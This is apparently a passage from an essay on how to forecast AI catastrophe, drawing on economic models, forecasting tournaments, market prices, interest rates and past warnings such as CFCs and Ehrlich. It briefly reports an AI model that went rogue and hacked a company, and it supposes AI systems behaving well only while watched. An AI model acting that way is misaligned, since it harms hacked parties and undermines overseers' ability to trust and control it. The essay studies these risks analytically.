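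The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, was already working on a new version, in which his median forecast moved to about 2030.

Cowen had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) he called the episode a vindication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this absurd. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he accepted several of titotal's corrections and agreed that the model should have allowed for more uncertainty. But he argued that an expert had just reviewed the work in public, in more depth than a journal would have. He also thought titotal was applying the standards of physics to a question people have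 to make decisions about anyway.

The best answer to Mowshowitz came from a commenter, who argued that referees would have seen the model before a million other people did, and that most of those people will never read the critique. That seems right, but it is an argument for review before publicity, which does not have to be done by a journal. Titotal could find the errors because the team had published its code and answered questions, and referees do not always get code or answers.

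The deeper problem, which no reviewer could have fixed, was that the data could not be used to determine which growth curve was right. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecasters therefore had to choose between such curves by judgement. Still, a forecast of superhuman coders by a certain date can be publicly shown to be wrong, which makes it easier to test than a probability of extinction.

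### How economists forecast something new

In *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, Kling recalls a 1940s dispute among economists over models and data. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell were tracking business cycles through indicators such as pig iron production. Tjalling Koopmans attacked their approach in a 1947 review called "Measurement without Theory", and his side prevailed for the rest of the century. Cowen thinks finance has since moved away from theory, because machine learning with little theory now predicts returns better than traditional models do. That method needs a great deal of past data, so it is no help with an event that has never happened.

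The best-known argument for theory is Robert Lucas's "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). Lucas warned that a pattern in past data may disappear when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. In the 1960s, American data suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in 1975 inflation and unemployment both reached about 9 per cent.

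Economics teachers often use Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold, to explain the Lucas critique. Nobody has ever robbed it. A forecaster who looked only at the record would find no connection between guards and robberies, and might advise the government to save money by dismissing the guards. A better forecaster would start from what thieves want and know, which would stay the same after the guards left.

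Models that rest on causes of this kind are called structural models. Jacob Marschak explained in 1953 when a forecaster needs one. In an example like his, with invented figures, a firm pays a tax of £2 on each tonne it sells. Its records show a profit of £1,000 when it sells 100 tonnes and £900 when it sells 80. If the tax stays the same, the firm needs only these records to see that it should sell 100. If the tax is about to rise to £10 for the first time, the firm can subtract the extra £8 a tonne from its recorded profits. That leaves £200 from selling 100 tonnes and £260 from selling 80, so it should sell 80. The firm can work this out in advance because it knows exactly how the tax affects profit and has good reason to think that its customers and production costs will not change.

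The economist James Heckman distinguishes three tasks: evaluating a policy that has already been tried, forecasting its effects in a new setting, and forecasting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Card and Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants is an example of the first. Forecasting the effects of something untried requires breaking it down into familiar parts and assuming that those parts will behave as they did before. Economists who follow Marschak and Heckman therefore look for a track record in the parts and don't require one for the new thing itself.

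### Predicting BART's passengers

Daniel McFadden, who shared the Nobel prize with Heckman in 2000, ran a famous test of this approach. In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was about to get a new railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). McFadden's team collected data on how 771 commuters travelled to work before they could use BART, and estimated how much weight they gave to each dollar and each minute spent driving, riding, walking or waiting. The team then described BART in the same terms, as a combination of fares and minutes.

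The model gives each way of travelling a score V, which is higher if it is cheap and quick. The share of people who choose option i is

e^(Vᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^V over all the options).

For example, suppose driving scores 2 and the bus scores 0. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so 88 per cent of people drive. A new train that scores −0.5 has an exponential of 0.61, and its predicted share is 0.61 ÷ (7.39 + 1 + 0.61), or about 7 per cent, although nobody has ever taken it.

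After BART opened, the team contacted the same commuters again:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus, walking to the stop | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Bus, driving to the stop | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BART, driving to the station | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| **BART in total** | **6.3%** | **6.2%** |

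The official forecast for BART had been 15 per cent. McFadden's success was partly luck, since the errors for driving and buses were much larger than the error for BART. It was also less complete than the table suggests. Kenneth Train, McFadden's research assistant, later wrote that the model had originally included walking to BART and had predicted twelve times too many walkers. The team had expected this part of the model to carry over, but even for a railway it did not, mainly because the neighbourhoods around BART stations made walking there a different experience from walking to a bus stop.

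### What could stay the same for AI

BART ridership was predictable because commuters' dislike of cost and delay changed little when the trains arrived, and because BART's fares and journey times were similar to those they already knew. Some parts of AI risk are stable in this way. A virus spreads according to how it infects people, whether a person or an AI designed it, so epidemiologists could use their existing equations to model an outbreak of an AI-designed pathogen. They would find it much harder to estimate the chance that somebody makes and releases one, but they could break that process into steps, such as obtaining materials and succeeding in the laboratory, and test how much AI helps with each.

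Researchers have also found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its developers use more computing power. This pattern has held over a very wide range and is about as close to a stable parameter as AI research has, but it does not show at what point a model becomes able to do something dangerous.

For loss of control, the counterpart of commuters' tastes is an AI system's goals. Developers change these goals whenever they train a new model, often without knowing exactly how, so estimates from one model may not hold for the next. The Lucas critique also applies, since a system that behaves well because people are watching might behave differently once they stop, just as thieves who stay away from Fort Knox might try to rob it if the guards left. Nobody has found a parameter that is known to stay fixed, so nobody can yet forecast loss of control as McFadden forecast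 BART's passengers.

Sceptics can reasonably conclude that a model of loss of control only restates its maker's assumptions. Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the results in Growiec and Prettner's table are no more reliable than the guesses behind them, and readers may trust a guess more once it has been used in an equation. That is a good reason not to treat these figures as measurements, but it does not show that the risk is small, because there would be no tested model whether or not the danger was real.

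Writing the assumptions down is still worthwhile, because it shows which of them the conclusion depends on. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the choice of what level of consumption makes life barely worth living can raise the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 9 per cent. Few readers of an essay about the benefits and dangers of AI would think to ask about that level. In AI 2027, much depended on how quickly the horizon's doubling time shrank. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months. At 5 per cent it takes 90 months, and at zero it never happens. People who disagree about AI 2027 can argue about that percentage and look for evidence on it.

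One person who answered Cowen's challenge offered $300 for a model of a similar question, how much an AI system would gain from improving itself. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, can make itself faster by recompiling its own code, but the gains soon run out. If each round of improvement brings half the gain of the last, the total can never exceed twice the first gain, but if each brings 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit. AI companies could help settle which case is closer to AI research by publishing how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

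## Forecasters' scores and market prices as evidence

Someone assessing a risk without past cases to count or a tested model can still ask whose judgement to trust. A forecaster's score on earlier predictions may be one guide. Share and bond prices may be another, since investors lose money when they misjudge the future.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject forecasters' scores as a guide. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar cases, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. They see no similar cases to count for human extinction from AI. Their example of a reliable theory is the one used for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones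 that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of attempts to estimate the computing power of a human-level system from that of the human brain. Those estimates rest on much shakier assumptions, and they don't address whether people would lose control of the system.

Forecasters have no past cases or theory to work from, so they rely on judgement alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to governments using such numbers, but not to companies or academics using them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction.

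### The tournament of 2022

The best data on these judgements come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to humanity's survival. The 169 participants answered up to 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds, and those who succeeded were paid. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored until then, so the organisers rewarded long-range answers according to how well participants predicted each other's forecasts.

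The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI accidentally wiped out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

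By the middle of 2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
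| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each row of the table, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. That would be strong evidence for shifting trust towards the experts if the results were independent, but they all have the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Treating the table as a single observation gives a ratio of about 2.5. The right figure is somewhere between the two, probably closer to 2.5.

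The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they knew more about AI, or only because they were more optimistic about technology in general. They also expected faster progress on climate technology, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

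The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend or another that predicted no change. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen.

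In an earlier experiment, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters again underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers adjusted by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

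A forecaster might consistently exaggerate rare dangers and still have a long record of good scores. Narayanan and Kapoor support this claim with a calculation that depends on the scoring method.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so scores closer to zero are better. The same forecaster scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't. Under either rule, people get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

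Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent. F is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95 per cent chance of the better log score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score.

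To check this, write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and p for the true probability of an event. F and G differ only when p is below ε. On such a question, G's Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)² on average. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033.

With the log score, F's average advantage on such a question is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)],

and over all questions this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

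Luck easily hides advantages this small. Let m be F's average advantage and s the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores, which measures how much luck moves that gap on a single question. F then has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead after

N = (1.645 × s / m)²

questions, where 1.645 comes from the normal curve.

Narayanan and Kapoor let F and G answer different questions. One forecaster may then get mostly near-certainties and the other mostly coin tosses, so s is large, about 0.71 for the log score and 0.28 for the Brier score. But a tournament normally sets everyone the same questions. On 99 questions in 100, F and G would then give identical answers and get identical scores, whatever happened. On the hundredth, the scores differ noticeably only if the unlikely event occurs, which has probability p. F then does worse by about 2(ε − p) on the Brier score, or by ln(ε/p) on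 the log score. The average squared gap is therefore about

- ∫₀^ε p × 4(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3 for the Brier score, so s ≈ 0.000058;
- ∫₀^ε p × [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4 for the log score, so s ≈ 0.005.

Putting these values into the formula for N gives:

| Questions needed | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, different questions | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same case with constant factors included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
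| Both forecasters answer the same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

So about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Counting events makes the reason easier to see. Of 81,000 questions, about 810 concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent. G's forecasts imply that eight of those events will happen and F's imply four, so the test depends on distinguishing between those two counts.

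A hundred thousand questions is still impractical, since it would take nearly 600 tournaments the size of the one in 2022. An organiser could cut the number to about 1,000 by asking only about events that F considers very unlikely. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer questions to detect. By the rule of three, if someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the record counts heavily against that person. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the overestimation of rare risks undetectable, although an organiser would struggle to find hundreds of unrelated, very unlikely events that will be settled soon. Their argument that extinction resembles nothing else is stronger than their statistical one, because someone who judges floods and bank failures well may have no special insight into AI.

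They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a number near the top of the range. If a forecaster thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 2 per cent or one in a million, the best report is the average, 1 per cent. That is near the top of the range, but it is also the correct probability given that uncertainty, so the rule has not biased the estimate.

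### Whether skill at milestones carries over

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible". They also expect restrictions on AI to increase the risk, and Hickman wanted to know by how much. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and nobody can later score forecasts that use them.

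Hickman also argued that people who state their beliefs as numbers make it easier to see what would change their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at about one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10 per cent. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had thought the attack 80 per cent likely, raises theirs only to 10.2 per cent.

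The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure. This slip in the example helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that a big attack would be worrying.

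Her real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question on it in December 2021, and within days the crowd's estimate was 34 per cent. It rose to 45 per cent by 28 January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while respected outlets were still publishing articles that said Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The example reflects well on forecasting, but those forecasters had more to go on than forecasters of human extinction from AI do, because they could follow reports of troops massing on a border and Russia had invaded Ukraine before.

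Hickman would also give less weight to people whom AI progress keeps surprising. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept that skill in predicting AI milestones is measurable and useful. They and Hickman disagree about how far that skill extends. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad result probably understands how fast AI is improving, but the danger also depends on what the systems will aim at and whether people can stop them. Of the six probabilities Joseph Carlsmith multiplies to estimate the risk, milestone forecasts bear most directly on the first, a 65 per cent chance that people could build capable planning systems by 2070. Raising it to certainty would lift his total only from about 5 per cent to about 8. So some of the skill should carry over, and the superforecasters' failure on AI benchmarks is a reason to raise their 0.38 per cent estimate, but not to adopt the experts'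 3 per cent.

The tournament provides a direct but weak test of whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range risks. Accurate short-range forecasters did not share a view of those risks, as they might have if skill carried over strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and beliefs about each risk. But there were only 38 questions, only some of them about AI, and the groups barely differed in accuracy, so the test could easily have missed a real connection. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

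AI forecasters raise the same problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and that researchers now need to learn how quickly this ability fades on other kinds of question. He starts with conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Questions about AI policy are also conditional, since governments want to know how much a rule would reduce the danger. The AI systems behind the low disaster forecasts that Tim Harford cites have proved themselves, if at all, only on traditional questions.

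### Cowen asks for a price

Investors get feedback sooner than anyone forecasting for 2100. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) makes the usual case for listening to them. The argument is that asset prices combine the views of many people who are risking money, so prices should reflect a widespread belief that AI will transform the economy.

In the summer of 2026, a powerful OpenAI model went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, in Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026), Tyler Cowen challenged people worried about AI to propose a method for estimating, two or three years later, how much AI break-ins had added to the cost of cybersecurity. He also asked them to forecast that figure now, so it could be compared with the result, and to list any shares or other assets they had shorted, or bet would fall in price.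 His own list would be empty because he expects costs that society can muddle through.

The first two requests are reasonable. Break-ins are frequent and their victims can add up the losses, so anyone who forecast the cost would have a track record within a few years. A low cost would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction, but both Cowen and his opponents could learn something from the results in that time.

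On Marginal Revolution in early September, he quoted a chatbot's estimate that the big listed cybersecurity firms had lost 8 to 10 per cent of their value, or $65 billion to $80 billion, after news of the hack. They had since regained most of it. If AI were about to do truly terrible things, he asked, wouldn't the fall have been larger? He also cited the reinsurer Munich Re's forecast that the market for cyber insurance will grow from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion in 2030, roughly 13 per cent a year. He answers "Pick your market prices!" to people who say their fears are too big for any price to reflect.

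It is hard to know which way a price should move. More hacking makes a security firm's old products look worse and its new ones more necessary, so its shares could rise or fall. The effect on insurers' shares is also ambiguous. Marginal Revolution's *How are the market valuations for the U.S* (2026) reports that one fund of American insurance shares rose 12.0 per cent between 1 May and 3 September and another rose 14.1 per cent, while the wider market rose 7.3 per cent. Investors evidently didn't expect ruinous claims soon. But insurers can raise premiums when risks grow, they cap payouts, and they would face no claims after human extinction.

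Yglesias answered Cowen's third request by describing the financial advice he has had from people who worry about AI safety, most of which was to buy. He bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia on friends' advice, but didn't follow their suggestion to take a job at Anthropic for its shares. Some recommend call options on the whole market, which pay out if it rises steeply. These people expect AI to transform the economy, so the investors who disagree with them most are those who think AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that their portfolios look so much like an optimist's.

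As Noah Smith noted, people have also bet directly on fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of one such bet, agreed in mid-August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American GDP per person will grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against. At those stakes, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks such growth is more than 20 per cent likely (60 divided by 300), and worth opposing for anyone who thinks it is less likely. The bet therefore gives clear odds on growth, but not on danger from AI.

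In another post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen argued that buying shares proves little, because someone who is completely wrong about AI will still earn a normal return on them. He said that only a short position will lose money if the fear is misplaced. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it kills everyone, so betting on a fall would be either a mistake or pointless. Cowen therefore suggested keeping the shares and also spending a few thousand dollars a year on put options.

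Whether the options are worth buying depends on how worried the buyer is. Suppose, with invented figures, that $5,000 buys options that pay $100,000 if the market crashes within a year, and that an ordinary crash has a 3 per cent chance. The buyer puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent over ten years, or about 1 per cent a year, and thinks that in half of those cases a crash would come first, with enough time left to spend the money. The total chance of a payout is then 3.5 per cent, so the options are worth $3,500 on average, less than their price. She might still buy them, as people buy home insurance at a loss, but declining wouldn't show that she secretly thinks AI is safe. If she put extinction at 50 per cent over ten years, the same calculation would give about $6,300, more than the price, and Cowen would have a point. His argument would be weaker if she expected AI companies to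 stay hugely profitable until the end, because the crash would then never come.

### What interest rates would show

In "AGI and the EMH" (2023), Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, to judge whether investors expect powerful AI. The title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. Share prices can rise or fall when investors expect powerful AI, but real interest rates should rise whether people expect it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

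To see why, think of someone deciding whether to lend £100 for a year instead of spending it. She is a little impatient, and would rather have the money now. She may also die before the borrower repays her. And if she expects to be much richer next year, an extra £100 will mean less to her then. She will lend only if the interest makes up for all three:

r ≈ ρ + δ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. θ, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The exact version is 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ ÷ (1 − δ). With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, it gives:

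| What lenders expect | Growth a year | Extinction risk a year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0% | 3.0% |
| A boom | 10% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Danger without a boom | 2% | 2% | 5.1% |
| Both | 10% | 2% | 13.4% |

Some evidence supports each part of the formula. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish found that countries with higher real rates have tended to grow faster afterwards. On the fear of death, the economist Joel Slemrod reported in 1986 that Americans had saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater.

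Actual rates are far below those in the last three rows. At the end of 2025 the American government was paying a little under 2 per cent above inflation on ten-year bonds, compared with more than 4 per cent in January 2000, near the top of the internet boom. The Stanford tracker now lists interest rates as mild evidence of transformation, but rates have not come close to 11 per cent. Halperin and his co-authors concluded in 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next few decades. They argued that anyone who did expect it should either doubt that belief or bet on rising rates.

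The conclusion is sound for people who think transformation is nearly certain and close. It is much weaker for people with the estimates that made news in September. A lender who is sure of 10 per cent growth every year is an extreme case, so suppose instead that there is some chance, q, of extinction before a ten-year bond pays out, and that life otherwise goes on as usual. The bond is worthless to its owner in the bad case, so its price should fall by the fraction q. A boom that made everyone fabulously rich would have almost the same effect, because the repayment would hardly matter to anyone. Spread over ten years, the effect on the interest rate is modest unless q is large:

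| Chance of extinction within ten years | Rise in the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 7.4 points |

If every investor shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent, the rate would be only about a point higher. Real rates on these bonds rose by nearly three points between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation, so an extra point from AI would be hard to detect. Comparing the rate with the formula's prediction wouldn't reveal it either, because the formula gives 3 per cent for ordinary times and actual rates have often been lower. Today's rates are good evidence that investors as a group don't see an even chance of extinction within ten years, but they don't show whether the group's estimate is 10 per cent or zero.

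A high interest rate would be no easier to interpret. Lenders would want higher rates whether they expected an economic boom or extinction, so a jump to 8 per cent would show that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected to survive it.

### Nobody collects on extinction

Halperin and his co-authors argue that interest rates would rise if enough people expected to die soon. Such people have reason to spend more and save less today, which makes lenders scarce and pushes rates up. The standard objection is that no price will reflect the end of the world, because no one can profit from being right about it. They reply that the interest rate doesn't depend on anyone collecting afterwards, because people enjoy the extra spending while they are alive.

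That works when the belief is widespread, but when only a few people hold it, their spending has little effect because everyone else is glad to lend at a slightly better rate. A few believers could move the price only by betting heavily, for example by shorting long-term bonds, and that bet pays only if other investors come to share their belief before the disaster. A fund manager who made the bet in 2023 and expected the panic in 2030 might lose money and clients for years. Market prices are therefore weakest as evidence when the worried people are few or not very rich, which may well be true of people who worry about AI.

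The economist Bryan Caplan bets against predictions of the end of the world by paying the pessimist first, since a pessimist who turned out to be right could not collect afterwards. In 2017 he gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around in 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, on the blog Bet On It, announces a new bet that will double Caplan's money in less than four years if he wins. Caplan adds that anyone who took the pessimists' belief seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the last years, but that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so.

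Repaying Caplan double after four years amounts to borrowing at 19 per cent interest. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 8 per cent should do that instead, because extinction would cancel either debt. Refusing his bet is therefore not evidence of what a person believes. His question about borrowing in general is a better test, but the answer depends on how likely the person thinks extinction is. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years justifies paying about one extra percentage point of interest a year, and most personal loans already cost more than that above the rate on safe savings. Someone who put the chance at 90 per cent should be willing to pay more than 25 extra points, and it would be fair to ask why such a person is still saving for retirement.

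## How warnings made before any harm have turned out

Each of Caplan's bets tests one pessimist's predictions. A sceptic can also ask how often such warnings have proved right overall, since some are now old enough to check. Those most similar to today's warnings about AI were based on theory and made before anyone was known to have been harmed.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that gases from spray cans might be destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The gases, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), react with almost nothing near the ground. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they must therefore last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom could then destroy ozone again and again:

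Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

When scientists first warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, nobody had observed any loss. James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, at levels suggesting that nearly all the CFCs industry had ever released were still in the atmosphere, and had written in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. But scientists could test each step of the theory separately. Within about three years, balloon flights had found that CFCs thinned out at the heights where ultraviolet light should break them up, and had detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms in the reactions the theory described.

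The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the size of the danger was still very uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. In 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. Chemists soon worked out that icy clouds over the pole greatly speed up the release of chlorine, so Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause but had not foreseen where the worst loss would occur or how fast it would happen.

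In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments ended almost all CFC use. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without these controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

Both people who would act on theory and people who would wait for data can cite the history of CFCs. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered. Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, after the discovery but before anyone had counted any resulting skin cancers. The delay prolonged the damage, because CFCs last for decades, and the Antarctic ozone layer will probably not recover until the 2060s.

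### Ehrlich's famines and the price of tin

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. His theory, close to that of Malthus, was that farmers could not keep up with a world population that was doubling about every 35 years. He also had observations to support it, since India's harvests had failed in 1965 and 1966 and the country depended on American grain.

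Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, many of them in countries at war or under terrible governments. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because of fertiliser and new varieties that Norman Borlaug had bred. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famine he predicted, because Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when his book came out, and he had said that no such effort would be enough.

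In 1980, the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. The world gained more than 800 million people in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper:

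| Metal | Approximate change in price after inflation, 1980–1990 |
|---|---|
| Copper | −18% |
| Chromium | −40% |
| Nickel | −4% |
| Tin | −72% |
| Tungsten | −57% |

Chromium fell from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound and tin from $8.72 to $3.88, while prices in general rose by almost 60 per cent. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's win over Ehrlich is weaker evidence than the failed famine forecast, although economists like the story. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski looked at other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in most of them. Simon still had the better theory, because it included a response to scarcity that Ehrlich's left out. He argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it or use something else.

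*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) treats Ehrlich as a forerunner of today's AI pessimists. Recht thinks both took an exponential curve, assumed it would continue and concluded that everyone would die. He includes *The Limits to Growth* (1972) in the comparison, which used a computer model called World3 to give similar fears "scientific rigor". That book should be judged separately from Ehrlich's, because its main scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century and so has not clearly failed yet.

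### Two fears that scientists could test

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told colleagues who were planning the atomic bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. No one had ever set off a nuclear explosion, so there was no record to consult. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the air would not ignite, and the army tested the first bomb in July 1945.

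Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished the fullest surviving calculation in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused about as readily as physics allows, then compared the energy released with the energy radiated away at each temperature. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but by a factor of only about 1.6 at the worst one, which was far hotter than any bomb. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

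In 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout made hundreds of people ill. The 1946 calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere was safer than theirs in one respect. It assumed the worst about the reaction it covered, so a poor estimate of that reaction's speed could not have overturned its conclusion, although a reaction that nobody had thought of might have.

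Biologists faced a similar problem when they learned to move genes between species. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. No one had fallen ill when, in 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories to stop the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of them under strict containment.

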